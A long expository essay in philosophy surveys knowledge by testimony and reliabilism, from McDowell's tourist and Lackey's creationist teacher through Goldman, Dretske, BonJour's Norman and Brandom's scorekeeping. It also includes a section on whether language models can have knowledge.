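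Faulkner objects to the view, which McDowell may seem to hold, that hearing about a cathedral is a way of perceiving it. He argues that someone who sees a leaf has the leaf in front of her, while someone who is told about a leaf has a speaker in front of her, and what she thinks depends first of all on what the speaker says. McDowell agrees with most of this. He says explicitly that the hearer doesn't experience the fact and knows it only by way of having heard someone say it. He denies only that the speaker's statement must therefore serve as a premise from which the hearer infers the rest.

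Faulkner has a better objection. A hearer understands a lie exactly as he understands an honest report. In the case of the candle, McDowell can say that the person in front of the mirror merely seems to see something, but he can't say that the victim of a joke merely seems to understand, because the victim does understand. The two tourists share this understanding, and it is natural to think that any reasons they have begin with it. McDowell can reply that a shared element needn't be the whole of what either of them has, and that only one of them has heard from somebody where the cathedral is. That reply is consistent, but it doesn't do much to persuade anyone who wonders why a difference that lies entirely in the passer-by should count as a difference in the tourist's reasons.

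If somebody asks the tourist whether the woman could have been joking, he is in an awkward position, because he hasn't ruled it out. McDowell suggests that this threatens at most the claim that the tourist *knows that he knows* where the cathedral is. McDowell also leaves room for saying that the tourist learns at once where the cathedral is and that his informant is trustworthy. This second suggestion looks too easy. If the tourist reasoned that the woman must be reliable because she had said the cathedral was behind the square and he now knew that it was, he would have made no progress in finding out whether to trust her.

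### What a bird gets from an alarm call

The 1980 paper begins its account of telling with creatures that have no communicative intentions. *Significado y comunicación asertórica* (García Suárez, 1985), a critical study of the paper, describes its example of a bird that perceives a predator and gives a characteristic squawk. Other birds that hear the squawk end up in the same state of information as if they had perceived the predator themselves. Perception helps an animal to survive by supplying information about its surroundings, and a disposition to squawk extends that benefit to birds that did not perceive the predator. McDowell calls such signals "epistemic surrogates" for the things they represent.

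So the listening bird gains roughly what it would have gained by glimpsing the hawk. It doesn't come to think that another bird has told it something, and it has nothing to accept or reject.

Faulkner infers from McDowell's principles that the bird doesn't know there is a hawk, because it behaves instinctively and has no standing in the space of reasons. McDowell himself doesn't say so. In "Knowledge by Hearsay" he restricts his claim about the space of reasons to rational animals, and explains in a note that he does this to leave room for extending the concept of knowledge to other animals, as he later did. The two papers commit him only to saying that the bird gets information, but not in the way a person gets knowledge from being told.

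McDowell thinks it plausible that human assertion descends from signalling of this kind and is now "under intentional control". He expects children to repeat some of that history. A small child who hears that the dog is in the garden responds at first by "something like conditioned reflex". She takes in the fact about the dog before she has any idea that the words express somebody's belief. She realises only later that people have beliefs, that some of these are wrong, and that speakers don't always say what they think. By the standard of "Knowledge by Hearsay", the child isn't yet a responsible hearer. McDowell quotes Wittgenstein's remark that children learn facts from people long before they learn that some informants are unreliable. He treats the body of beliefs we absorb in this way as a different kind of knowledge through language, and sets it aside.

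For a person, understanding adds awareness of what the speaker is doing. The woman intends to tell the tourist where the cathedral is. He recognises her intention, she can see that he does, and nothing about it is hidden. McDowell says that this much gets across whenever a hearer understands a properly executed statement, but information about the cathedral gets across only if all goes well. Because the tourist knows that somebody is making a claim, he can ask how she knows or decide not to believe her. He can also go back later and complain, whereas a bird that flies off at a false alarm can't blame the bird that called.

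The contrast may be too sharp. If Armstrong is right about vervet monkeys, one mind can communicate with another without either having any such intention, and McDowell's account of instinctive signals doesn't describe such an exchange very well. But McDowell only needs to claim that a human hearer normally has this awareness, and Armstrong's example doesn't count against that.

The more serious complaint is that McDowell makes telling too much like squawking. He compares the function of communication with the heart's function of pumping blood, and treats a false statement as a defective use of a capacity that yields knowledge when it works properly. García Suárez objects that when someone is trying to deceive you, the malfunction would be your ending up well informed. He also denies that signs affect us in the same way as the things they stand for. For example, the name "Brigitte Bardot"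 is much less stimulating than the actress.

The joke about Bardot is a little unfair, since McDowell meant an effect on what the hearer takes to be the case. The liar is a harder problem. McDowell's best answer is that the purpose of a lie differs from the function of assertion, and that the lie depends on that function. Nobody could deceive a tourist by giving false directions if people never learned the way from directions. This answer is reasonable as far as it goes, because it shows that informing people can't be just one use of assertion among many. But it doesn't show that a liar fails to communicate, which McDowell's wording implies.

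As Faulkner writes, learning to talk and to give reasons is also "an initiation into the possibilities of expressiveness and deceit". A bird whose squawk works properly will squawk when a hawk is in front of it, whereas a person decides whether to speak and what to say. Faulkner also doubts McDowell's story that language began as a way of passing on facts. Émile Durkheim traced language to ecstatic gatherings, and Claude Lévi-Strauss to systems of exchange between families, and on those stories its original purpose would have been different. Since nobody knows which story is true, McDowell's account of the tourist should not depend on his own. "Knowledge by Hearsay" makes its case without relying on the comparison with birds.

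### Between evidence and trust

Philosophers usually divide theories of testimony into two camps. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs independent evidence that what he hears is likely to be true. They treat a person's saying something as a fact like any other, and the hearer needs to have learned what it is a sign of. Elizabeth Fricker defends a moderate version in "Against Gullibility" (1994). On her view, the tourist needs grounds for thinking that this woman is sincere and well informed about this matter, but he doesn't have to show that people in general are trustworthy. He gets some of those grounds by watching her as she speaks.

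Non-reductionists think that we may believe what people tell us unless we have a reason not to. C. A. J. Coady argues for this in his book *Testimony* (1992), partly by attacking David Hume's claim that we believe reports because we have found that they usually match the facts. None of us has checked more than a tiny fraction of the reports we rely on. If we appeal instead to what people in general have found, we are relying on their reports again.

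An example from Faulkner shows how McDowell's view differs from reductionism and non-reductionism. A hotel is on fire, and the night porter runs upstairs shouting "Fire!" The guests don't recognise his voice, and for all they know the shouts come from a drunk. A reductionist will say that it would be sensible for them to get out of bed, but that they don't know there is a fire until they have some reason to think the shouter credible. A non-reductionist will say that they are entitled to believe him straight away. McDowell will say that they can know there is a fire, because somebody who knows is telling them. On his view, they could not have learned of the fire from a drunk who shouted the same thing as a prank while the lobby happened to be burning.

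McDowell is usually classified as a non-reductionist. Parrott (2025), in *Expression, testimony, and other minds*, finds similar ideas in Coady and Burge, who both treat testimony as importantly like perception. But McDowell also rejects a default presumption that speakers are sincere and competent. When Fricker remarked that she wouldn't like to be obliged to form beliefs on such a presumption, he replied that he wasn't defending one, "as if gullibility were an epistemic right". In his view, Fricker's evidence and her opponents' presumption are both meant to fill the gap in the tourist's argument, and he doesn't think the tourist's knowledge rests on an argument at all. He also disagrees with Burge, who thinks that a hearer is initially as entitled to believe a liar as to believe an honest speaker.

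In practice McDowell and Fricker ask hearers to behave similarly. Both want the tourist to notice the giggling friend with the camera. They disagree about a hearer who has noticed no reason for trust or distrust, like the guests in the hotel. Fricker requires some positive ground for trusting the speaker, and McDowell requires only that the hearer would have reacted to a ground for distrust. His view seems right about the fire but less so about an unsigned note pushed under the door, which offers so few signs of honesty or deceit that being sensitive to them hardly protects anyone. McDowell could say that believing such a note is irresponsible, but then he needs to explain why the absence of signs is itself a reason for doubt, and his explanation will probably resemble Fricker's demand for positive grounds.

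### The teacher who doesn't believe her lesson

Jennifer Lackey's "Testimonial Knowledge and Transmission" (1999) argues that hearers can gain knowledge from a speaker who lacks it, although the idea that hearers pick up knowledge speakers put into the public domain naturally suggests that the speaker must have it first. In her example, a schoolteacher is a devout creationist, but her school requires her to teach the theory of evolution and keep her own opinions to herself. She reads reliable library books, prepares accurate notes, and tells her class that human beings evolved from earlier species. The children believe her.

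Lackey holds that the children now know that people evolved and that the teacher doesn't, because she doesn't believe it. Radford's quiz contestant is supposed to know a date without believing it, but he merely lacks confidence in his answer. The teacher has considered the theory of evolution and thinks it false, so his case doesn't show that she knows. If she doesn't, the children can't have received their knowledge from her.

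One reply is that McDowell never said a speaker must know something for hearers to learn it from her. His principle describes what can happen when a speaker does know something, and leaves open whether hearers might sometimes learn from a speaker who doesn't. This reading of his principle is correct, but it raises a problem. The children's situation looks exactly like the tourist's, since they understand someone who seems to know her subject and have no reason to doubt her. If a reliable route from the library to the classroom is enough to give the children knowledge, one may wonder why a reliable route from the cathedral to the tourist isn't enough to give it to him, without any talk of guarantees.

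Another reply is that the knowledge comes from the biologists who wrote the books, and the teacher merely relays it. An interpreter can pass on what a scientist says without believing it, and nobody would conclude that the audience had learned from someone who didn't know. This reply handles Lackey's original case fairly well, because the teacher there does rely on other people's statements. But it doesn't work for Peter Graham's version, in which the creationist teacher digs up a fossil showing that early humans lived in the area, which nobody had discovered before. She doesn't believe it, but she tells the class what the fossil shows. She isn't relaying what any biologist said, yet the children still seem to learn something true from a well-informed source.

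Robert Audi denies that the children know, because their teacher says what the school requires and would have taught them something false if the school had required that. This would be a good objection if schools set their syllabuses at random. But when a school requires evolution because it is well established, the teacher's obedience is a fairly good guide to the truth. Many children must have learned chemistry from teachers who no longer cared whether it was true.

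So the claim that nobody can learn from a speaker who lacks the knowledge is probably false. McDowell's account doesn't need this claim, but without it the account describes only one way people learn from others, rather than testimony in general.

An example of Peacocke's tests McDowell's positive claim. Mary sometimes decides whether it is raining by looking out of the window and sometimes by using astrology. Today she has looked, and she tells a friend that it is raining. Peacocke says that the friend can't learn this from her even though Mary knows it. McDowell agrees, but points out that the friend presumably knows about the astrology. He wonders about a stranger who doesn't, and he accepts in general that the same trust can be irresponsible for one hearer and reasonable for another who knows less. That suggests that the stranger does learn from Mary that it is raining. A reliabilist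 will find this hard to accept, since the stranger would have believed Mary just as readily on a day when she had used astrology. McDowell can only repeat that today she had looked, and that knowing always takes some luck.

### What the account asks of hearers and speakers

On McDowell's account, a hearer has to understand the words and see that someone is telling him something. He also needs to have learned, as a small child hasn't, that people can be wrong and can lie, and he must be disposed to react to signs of either. He doesn't need to know the speaker's track record or be able to answer a sceptic.

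Parrott thinks this leaves out something important. He favours the assurance view, on which a speaker who tells you something gives you her word. To learn from her, you must know that she intends to inform you. You can't get that knowledge from testimony, because you would then need someone to tell you that she was telling you. Parrott thinks you get it from her expressive behaviour. McDowell needn't deny that you must know her intention, since his 1980 paper already requires hearer and speaker to be mutually aware of it. But he would resist saying that the tourist's knowledge of the cathedral is *based on* knowledge of her intention, because that would make her intention the first premise of an argument.

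The speaker has to know what she is talking about and say it intelligibly. She needn't be able to prove it, and may have forgotten how she learned where the cathedral is. But if she only guesses correctly, the tourist reaches the cathedral without having learned the way from someone who knew it, however sensibly he chose whom to ask. The same would be true of directions from a language model if it turned out to have no knowledge to express. Dewhurst treats knowledge as a requirement of assertion itself, so that nobody correctly asserts what she doesn't know. By that standard, Lackey's teacher makes an incorrect assertion each time she tells the class that human beings evolved, even though this is true and her job requires her to say it.

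## Reliabilism: reliable response can be enough for knowledge

The children in Lackey's example seem to learn about evolution because the information reaches them reliably from the library, whatever their teacher believes. Reliabilists think that knowledge in general works like this, whether or not the knower can defend her belief. In a note published in 1931, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed a similar view, on which someone knows a thing if she is right about it, is certain of it, and came to believe it in a reliable way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism*, the note attracted no attention at the time. Philosophers developed the idea in earnest only in the 1960s and 1970s, after they had begun looking for a new account of knowledge in response to Gettier's cases.

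### Armstrong's thermometer

The Australian philosopher David Armstrong developed the idea for beliefs that people don't infer from anything else, such as the belief that the room has got colder. When a good thermometer shows 20°C, the laws of nature and the way the instrument is made guarantee that the room is at 20°C. Armstrong thinks that a non-inferential belief is knowledge when the laws of nature and the believer's makeup guarantee in the same way that the belief is true.

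His exact condition is a little more complicated. Suppose Anna believes, without inferring it, that a thing c has a property J. Her belief is knowledge if she has some property H such that anyone who has H and believes that c is J is right. H might be the property of having normal eyesight and looking at c from close by in daylight. H must also be a property that people could have on other occasions. Otherwise H could be the property of looking at c at the very moment when c happens to be J, and every lucky guess would count as knowledge.

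Armstrong defends this condition in *Non-Inferential Knowledge (2)* (1973), a chapter of his book *Belief, Truth and Knowledge*. He argues that without the lawlike connection, Anna wouldn't know, because someone in her position could just as well have held a false belief. He then argues that the connection must be sufficient as well as necessary, because it is hard to find anything else that non-inferential knowledge requires.

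The first part of this is convincing. The second is a challenge to other philosophers to name a further requirement, and Sellars had already named one, that the observer must recognise the authority of her own reports. Armstrong needs cases in which someone plainly knows something without meeting that requirement. A good example is the toddler who watched his father put the biscuits in the cupboard.

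### Goldman's reliable processes

Alvin Goldman, the American philosopher who did most to make reliabilism a leading theory, set out to explain justification in "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979). He avoided words like "evidence" and "reasonable", which he thought needed explaining just as much. He noted that we call beliefs justified when they come from perception, memory or good reasoning, which mostly produce true beliefs, and unjustified when they come from wishful thinking, guesswork or hasty generalisation, which tend to produce false ones. He concluded that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces a high ratio of true beliefs to false ones. This requires less than a guarantee from the laws of nature, which few human beliefs have.

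Goldman left the required ratio vague because he thought our ordinary idea of justification is vague too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) says that it need not be 100 per cent but must presumably be a good deal higher than 50. For beliefs that people infer from other beliefs, Goldman adds that the starting beliefs must themselves be justified, since even valid reasoning usually leads to false conclusions when it starts from false beliefs.

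For example, an expert and a novice bird-watcher both see a pink-spotted flycatcher land on a branch and immediately believe that it is one. The expert's brain has matched what he sees to what he remembers of flycatchers, while the novice has jumped to a conclusion because he is excited. The expert may be no better than the novice at explaining how he identified the bird, but only he used a reliable process.

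Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, finds these observations suggestive but not conclusive. The processes Goldman approves of also tend to leave people with good evidence, so an evidentialist, who thinks justification depends on evidence, can explain the same verdicts. Beddor thinks reliabilism's link between justification and truth is more distinctive. If we want justified beliefs partly because we want true ones, that makes more sense if justified beliefs are usually true.

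A reliable process can be right by luck, so a true belief that is justified in Goldman's sense isn't always knowledge. In a 1976 paper, Goldman had required that a perceiver be able to tell the truth apart from all the relevant alternatives. If the room with the real candle is in a house full of mirrors, a visitor who sees the candle doesn't know it is there, because she couldn't have told it from a reflection and might easily have been looking at one. She does know if the mirrors are only imagined, because a reflection is then not a relevant alternative. McDowell would say that she has a perfect reason in both cases, since she sees the candle. Goldman's verdict on the house full of mirrors seems more natural, though he never defined exactly when an alternative is relevant.

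### An alarm that is usually false

Applying these conditions to the bird in the flock requires some numbers. Suppose that a predator is present on 1% of occasions. The flock's sentinel calls on 95% of those, and also on 2% of the occasions when no predator is there. That sounds like an excellent sentinel. Over 10,000 occasions, this is what happens:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
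| Predator | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No predator | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 293 alarms are true. The same result follows from Bayes's theorem:

P(predator | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99) ≈ 0.32.

About 32% of alarms are true, even though the sentinel notices nearly every predator. Predators are so rare that even a low false-alarm rate results in more false alarms than true ones.

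If the listening bird believes there is a predator every time it hears a call, it will be wrong about two times in three. On Goldman's view such a belief isn't justified, even when a hawk really is coming. Flying off is still sensible, because responding to a false alarm does the bird little harm, but the bird can do it without knowing that there is a predator.

But the sentinel responds correctly, by calling or keeping quiet, on 9,797 occasions out of 10,000, or about 98%. If the process that produces the listener's belief is "going by whether the sentinel calls", it looks very reliable. If the process is "believing there is a predator when the sentinel calls", it is right 32% of the time. Both descriptions are accurate, so a reliabilist has to say which one counts, and her verdict may depend on the answer. Philosophers call this the generality problem.

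Here the narrower description is surely the right one. A sentinel that never called would be correct 99% of the time, but nobody would think its silence helped the flock know about predators. A signal can therefore have a high overall rate of correct response and still be bad at its purpose. The example doesn't solve the generality problem, however, because we can always narrow a description until it fits only this call on this morning, and then the process is either 100% reliable or not reliable at all.

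### Dretske on information

Fred Dretske, another American reliabilist, set a much higher standard in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). He held that a signal carries the information that something is true only if, given what the receiver already knows, the signal raises the probability that it is true from below 1 to exactly 1. The receiver then knows it is true if this information causes her to believe it.

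The flock's alarm raises the probability of a predator from 1% to 32%, so it carries information about predators under the looser definition that researchers of animal signals use. It doesn't carry the information that a predator is there under Dretske's definition. It may carry the information that another bird has called, but the listener needs to know whether there is a predator.

Improving the signal brings out how far apart Goldman and Dretske are. Suppose the listener waits until two sentinels have called, and suppose they make their mistakes independently. Both will call on about 90% of the occasions with a predator and on only 0.04% of the others, so about 96% of these double alarms will be true. That is probably good enough for Goldman. It still isn't good enough for Dretske, and a hundred sentinels wouldn't be either, unless the remaining possibility of error somehow dropped out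 altogether. (Real birds often call because their neighbours have called, so a second alarm is usually worth much less than this.)

Dretske was this strict because he thought information should be preserved when it is passed along a chain. If one message carries the information that a second message is true, and the second carries the information that a hawk is coming, then the first should carry that information too. People rely on this principle whenever they copy a document or pass on news. It fails with a threshold of 95%. If each person in a chain of fourteen has an independent 5% chance of getting the message wrong, the chance that they all get it right is less than half.

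An obvious objection is that hardly anything has a probability of exactly 1, since thermometers break and people hallucinate. Dretske answers that only genuine possibilities count. The bore of a sound thermometer could in theory have changed since yesterday, but in practice it doesn't, so we can treat it as fixed when we learn the temperature from the reading. This is reasonable for thermometers, but it makes the definition less exact than it looks, because someone must decide which possibilities are genuine. No such decision could make the alarm meet the definition, because its false calls actually happen, 198 times in 10,000.

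A more recent version replaces the number with an appeal to normal conditions. As Beddor explains, the philosopher Daniel Greco holds that a state carries the information that something is so if conditions are normal and, under normal conditions, one is in that state only if it is so. On a calm day, the sentinel's call could give the listener knowledge if the sentinel makes all its mistakes in high wind, but not if it makes them at random in ordinary weather.

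### Animal knowledge

Goldman and Dretske can allow that an animal knows things, provided it has beliefs. Ernest Sosa and Hilary Kornblith give animals a more central place in their work.

Sosa compares a belief to an archer's shot. A skilful shot can hit the target by luck, as when one gust of wind blows the arrow off course and another blows it back. The archer deserves credit only if the arrow hits the target because of her skill. In the same way, Sosa says, a belief is animal knowledge if it is true because the believer exercised a competence. Most of what people know by looking is animal knowledge. Reflective knowledge also requires the believer to have a competent view that her belief comes from competence.

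Sosa's distinction between animal and reflective knowledge wouldn't settle the disagreement with Sellars, who doesn't count the animal sort as observational knowledge at all. Under the distinction, the toddler has animal knowledge, while Sellars's observer has reflective knowledge because she knows that her colour reports are reliable in daylight. Sosa thinks the toddler's knowledge is already good, though reflective knowledge would be better.

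Kornblith disagrees with both of them. In *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature* (2002) he argues that philosophers should study knowledge as chemists study gold. Gold is a natural kind, meaning its instances share an underlying nature that explains how they behave. Chemists discovered that nature by examining gold rather than what people mean by the word. Kornblith thinks knowledge is a natural kind too, and that scientists who study animal behaviour have already been investigating it.

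Kornblith argues roughly as follows. These scientists explain what an animal does partly by what it believes and wants. A true belief may be enough to explain why one animal succeeded on one occasion, but scientists also want to explain how a species comes to have its capacities. An animal needs to find food and avoid being eaten every day, in an environment that makes complicated demands on it, so natural selection will favour capacities that reliably give it true beliefs about that environment. Explaining those capacities therefore requires the idea of reliably produced true belief, which Kornblith identifies with knowledge. He thinks human knowledge is the same thing in a more intelligent animal.

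The flock is an awkward case for Kornblith because natural selection can favour a bird that flees at every alarm even when two alarms in three are false, so we can't assume that a successful response depends on reliably true belief. Kornblith can reply that the bird relies on being right about many other things, such as where the bush is and how far away, and would soon die if it were usually wrong about them. That seems right, and it lets him credit animals with a good deal of knowledge. But it requires us to examine each capacity separately, and it doesn't show that the bird knows there is a hawk.

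One can also accept everything Kornblith says about animals and doubt that it settles what knowledge is. Brandom, for example, thinks reliability counts only within a practice of giving reasons. Kornblith shows that reliable true belief is a useful category in biology, but a judge or a historian who asks what someone knew may be asking about a different category.

### Why a thermometer still doesn't know

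Reliabilists who require belief for knowledge can answer McDowell's remark about thermometers, but they need to say why a thermometer has no beliefs. Armstrong compared beliefs with thermometer readings but didn't think the readings were beliefs. He adopted Ramsey's idea that a belief is something like a map by which we steer, and a thermometer doesn't steer.

Dretske argues that having a belief must involve more than receiving information, because beliefs can be false and information, as he defines it, can't. If a signal makes the probability that a hawk is present 1, then a hawk is present. To have beliefs, a system must also be able to misrepresent things, that is, to get them wrong by its own standards.

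A thermometer stuck at 20°C in a freezing room seems to misrepresent the temperature. Dretske argues that it does so only because people made it to show the temperature and read it that way. If a stone happened to expand and contract as mercury does, nobody would say it had made a mistake when it cracked. An animal is different because it can acquire the function of indicating something for itself. Suppose a young bird learns to treat a certain call as a sign of hawks because the call went with hawks while the bird was learning. If a parrot later makes the same call, the bird wrongly takes a hawk to be there.

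Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, objected that the line between learning and using what one has learned is arbitrary. If the parrot's call would have triggered the same response during the lessons, perhaps the bird learned to recognise hawks-or-parrots and made no mistake. This is a serious problem for Dretske's account of how misrepresentation arises, but much less of one for his claim that believers must be capable of misrepresenting things, which is plausible whatever the right account is.

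### Norman and Truetemp

Requiring belief as well as reliability rules out the thermometer, but critics think this still counts too much as knowledge. Laurence BonJour (1980) imagined Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has never checked his hunches and has no evidence for or against the existence of clairvoyance, in himself or anyone else. One day Norman has a hunch that the President is in New York and believes it, and the President is in fact there.

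BonJour argues that Norman's belief about the President's location is irrational whatever he thinks about his powers. If he believes he is clairvoyant, he has no reason to. If he doesn't, then as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing where the President is, and he should dismiss the idea as a hunch. Simple reliabilism nevertheless counts his belief about the President's location as justified.

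Keith Lehrer's Mr Truetemp is even closer to Armstrong's comparison, because he has a thermometer in his head. In Beddor's telling, a surgeon performing routine brain surgery on him secretly implants a device that measures the temperature very accurately and produces matching thoughts. Truetemp later finds himself thinking that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside, and he believes this without checking. His belief is true and connected by law to a reliable thermometer, as Armstrong wanted, but it is hard to accept that he knows the temperature. People can't normally tell the temperature to half a degree, and he has no reason to think he is an exception.

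Goldman's original theory already denied justification to a belief if the believer had another reliable process available that would have led her to give the belief up. Under this condition, BonJour's Maud is unjustified, because she believes her hunches despite good evidence that she isn't clairvoyant. BonJour designed Norman to escape the condition by leaving him without evidence about whether he is clairvoyant. Goldman replied in 1986 that Norman does have a reason for doubt. If he were clairvoyant, he would surely have noticed by now that his odd hunches kept coming true. He hasn't, so ordinary good reasoning should make him doubt this one.

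This is a good reply, and it works for Truetemp as well. But it brings reliabilism closer to what Sellars and McDowell say about people who can reflect, since Norman now lacks knowledge because of what he could have worked out by thinking about it. A reliabilist can still deny that Norman knows while accepting that a dog does, by applying the condition only to creatures capable of the relevant kind of reasoning. A dog can't wonder why it should trust its nose, so it doesn't lose its knowledge by failing to wonder.

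Other reliabilists blame the origin of the ability. Jack Lyons suggests that a non-inferential belief is justified only if it comes from a "primal system", one that develops through both learning and innate constraints and whose workings the believer can't follow by introspection. This includes human eyesight but excludes a secret implant. He supports this with the example of an extraterrestrial, whom Beddor calls Nyrmoon, whose species evolved clairvoyance as an ordinary sense. When Nyrmoon has a hunch about where his president is, Lyons thinks he is justified in believing it, however unreflective he is.

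Most people will probably agree about Nyrmoon. Beddor adds a cousin, Noramoon, who was born without the sense but acquired an even better one an hour later through an accident with radioactive waste. He uses her to question whether origins matter as much as Lyons thinks. It seems odd that two relatives could rely on accurate senses all their lives and only one of them have justified beliefs, because of something that happened in the first hour.

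Another response, called approved-list reliabilism, explains the intuition away. On this view, people keep one mental list of processes they consider reliable and another of processes they consider unreliable. Clairvoyance resembles processes on the second list, so people call Norman unjustified even after being told that he is never wrong. This may well be how people judge Norman, but the explanation works less well for Truetemp, since nobody has a settled opinion about temperature implants. It also leaves open whether their judgements are right.

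The same response helps with the opposite objection. In one thought experiment, a demon gives Renée experiences just like ours but deceives her about everything. Her senses are completely unreliable, yet it seems harsh to call her unjustified in believing she is drinking coffee. An approved-list reliabilist can say that we approve of her beliefs because seeing and tasting are on the good list. Some philosophers instead judge her senses by how well they would work in normal conditions, where they can perform their function. That answer works if Renée came from a world like ours, but perhaps not if neither she nor her ancestors ever perceived anything real.

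The Norman and Truetemp cases show that a reliable process isn't enough to justify an adult who ought to find his own belief peculiar, but they don't show that he needed a positive argument for it. If Truetemp checked his temperature beliefs against a good thermometer for a week, he would have such an argument. A child who grew up with the implant and never had reason to be surprised would be a much harder case for BonJour.

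### Instrumental knowledge and language models

Some language models answer many kinds of question correctly most of the time, so reliabilism might seem to make it easy for them to know things. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 105 people on whether they do. About half of the respondents described themselves as philosophers and over a third as computer scientists. Asked whether language models know anything now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, compared with 31% and 34% of the computer scientists. The share of philosophers saying yes rose to 24% when they were asked whether such models could know things in theory, with 33% saying no.

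Eleven per cent of the philosophers is only about six people, and they were thinking of the models of 2024. Better models might have changed the minds of those who objected to the errors, but not of those who thought that the models had no beliefs. The philosophers' most popular definition of knowledge, favoured by 62%, was belief arising from intellectual virtue. That is related to Sosa's view, but the survey's version also requires the believer to be aiming at the truth, and it isn't obvious what that would mean for a language model.

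L. A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale, offers a way around the problem of belief in "Knowledge in Animals and Machines", which the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in January 2026. She defines instrumental belief and instrumental knowledge so that a language model can have both, even though she assumes that it has no model of the world. Instrumental knowledge still requires the language model to be sufficiently reliable.

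That condition has to apply subject by subject. A model may be right about nearly every European capital but wrong about the birthdays of half the minor poets it is asked about, so "answering questions" is far too broad a process to assess. Even "answering questions about capitals" may be too broad. Fierro and colleagues point out that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" but give "Hamburg" when the sentence is reworded. The generality problem is therefore practical here. To decide whether to trust an answer, someone needs to know how often the model is right about similar questions, and it is unclear which questions count as similar.

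It is harder to say whether instrumental belief is still belief. If any state that helps a system produce correct outputs counts as an instrumental belief, then a thermometer has instrumental beliefs about the temperature, and the belief requirement no longer excludes thermometers. Paul's term would then be a new name for reliable response. If an instrumental belief must also combine with the system's other states, as the tourist's belief about the cathedral combines with his belief about closing time, there is much more reason to call it a belief, but then we need evidence that a given model has one.

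Fierro and colleagues show what such evidence might look like. Their strictest notion of belief requires a system to accept a proposition and what follows from it, and to accept nothing that contradicts it. Llama 3, a small model from Meta, answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs. By the strict definition, it didn't know that platypuses are mammals. This seems too strict, since plenty of people would give the same four answers, and most of us think they know that a platypus is a mammal. But if the model had answered at random about fur and milk, there would have been little reason to think it believed anything about platypuses.

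Piccinini and Hetherington argue instead that knowing a fact is a kind of know-how, which includes being able to represent the fact, ground the representation in the fact, and use it to guide action when needed. On their account, an animal's nervous system does this by building internal models of its surroundings. A thermometer's reading is grounded in the temperature, but the thermometer doesn't use the reading to guide action. If Paul is right that language models have no model of the world, they can't have knowledge in this sense, however useful their answers are.

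Her assumption is too sweeping, though. In a 2022 paper, Kenneth Li and colleagues reported training a small network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from its internal activations, and when they altered those activations, the moves it predicted changed to fit the altered board. The network therefore has a model of a very small world and uses it, but the same may not be true for larger worlds. Keyon Vafa and colleagues found in 2024 that a network trained on taxi routes through New York nearly always gave valid directions, but that the street map implied by its answers contained streets that couldn't exist. It performed badly when they forced it to take detours, which someone who knows a city can usually manage.

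## Brandom: reliable response counts as knowledge only within a practice of giving reasons

Reliabilists who think knowledge requires belief can deny that a thermometer knows the temperature. Robert Brandom, McDowell's colleague at the University of Pittsburgh, replies that only something that can give and assess reasons has beliefs. But he agrees with reliabilists that a person who has this ability may know something without being able to defend it.

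Brandom asks what separates a parrot that reliably says "Raawk, that's red" in front of red things from a person who makes the same noise in the same circumstances. Wanderer (2008) explains in *Parrots*, a chapter of a book on Brandom, that Brandom wants to know by what standard we treat someone as one of us, a creature that talks and thinks, and isn't trying to show that people are superior.

### What the person can do

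The person and the parrot both respond reliably to red things, so reliability can't be what distinguishes them. As with the toddler and his sister, Brandom says that only one of them understands the words. The person can tell that if a tomato is red, it is probably ripe and can't be green all over. This is a practical skill, and she can have it without being able to state any rules. The parrot makes the noise, but nothing else it does depends on what the noise means.

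Unlike the parrot, a woman blind from birth can't pick out red things by looking. But she knows that ripe tomatoes are red and that nothing is red and green all over, and she can correct other people's mistakes about such things. On Brandom's account, she has the concept of red and lacks only one way of applying it. This seems right, because if understanding the word were mainly a matter of responding to red things, the parrot would be closer to understanding it than she is.

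Brandom's argument is weaker when he extends it from words to beliefs. He allows animals only states that resemble beliefs, which he marks with an asterisk. If such a state is correct and a reliable process produced it, the animal has "knowledge*", and Brandom accepts that an externalist account of knowledge* is the only kind anyone could give. The bird that flees from a real hawk might have it. McDowell, who thinks animals literally know things, cites Brandom among the philosophers who treat talk of animal knowledge as a courtesy. The asterisk doesn't explain much, because if a state guides what a dog does and can be wrong, it is hard to say what the dog lacks apart from the ability to discuss it.

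### Keeping score

Brandom describes conversation as a game in which people keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements. Someone who makes a claim takes on a commitment. She becomes responsible for the claim and for what follows from it, and other people may ask her to back it up. She has an entitlement if she is in a position to make the claim. Someone can be committed to a claim without being entitled to it, as when she announces the winner of a race that hasn't finished. Scorekeeping, which Brandom sets out at length in *Making It Explicit* (1994), is the practice of recording and updating everyone's commitments and entitlements, including one's own, and people mostly do it without noticing.

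Suppose Anna phones Ben, who works in an antique shop, about a vase she might buy, and he says "It's red." Anna treats him as committed to the vase's being red, and therefore to its not being green, whether or not he has thought about green. She also treats him as entitled to his claim, because he works there and she has no reason to doubt him. She can then tell her husband that the vase is red, and if he asks how she knows, she can refer him to Ben.

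A minute later Ben says "It's green." He hasn't taken back what he said before, so Anna now has him down for both claims. For Brandom, two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. Ben is therefore committed to both and entitled to neither. Anna has lost her own entitlement as well, because it came from his. She says "You told me it was red", and Ben explains that he was reading from the catalogue and has only now unwrapped the vase. Here is Anna's score:

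| | Ben's commitments | Ben's entitlements | What Anna claims herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben says "It's red" | red | red | red |
| Ben says "It's green" | red, green | neither | nothing for now |
| Ben withdraws "red" | green | green | green |

If a parrot in the shop squawked "red" and then "green", Anna might conclude that it was no use for telling colours, but she couldn't ask it which claim it wanted to keep.

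There is no official score, so people can assess the same claim differently. Ben's colleague Chloe knows that he unwrapped the vase beside a window with green glass in it. She agrees that he is committed to the claim that the vase is green, and she may think he had good reason to make it, but she won't make it herself.

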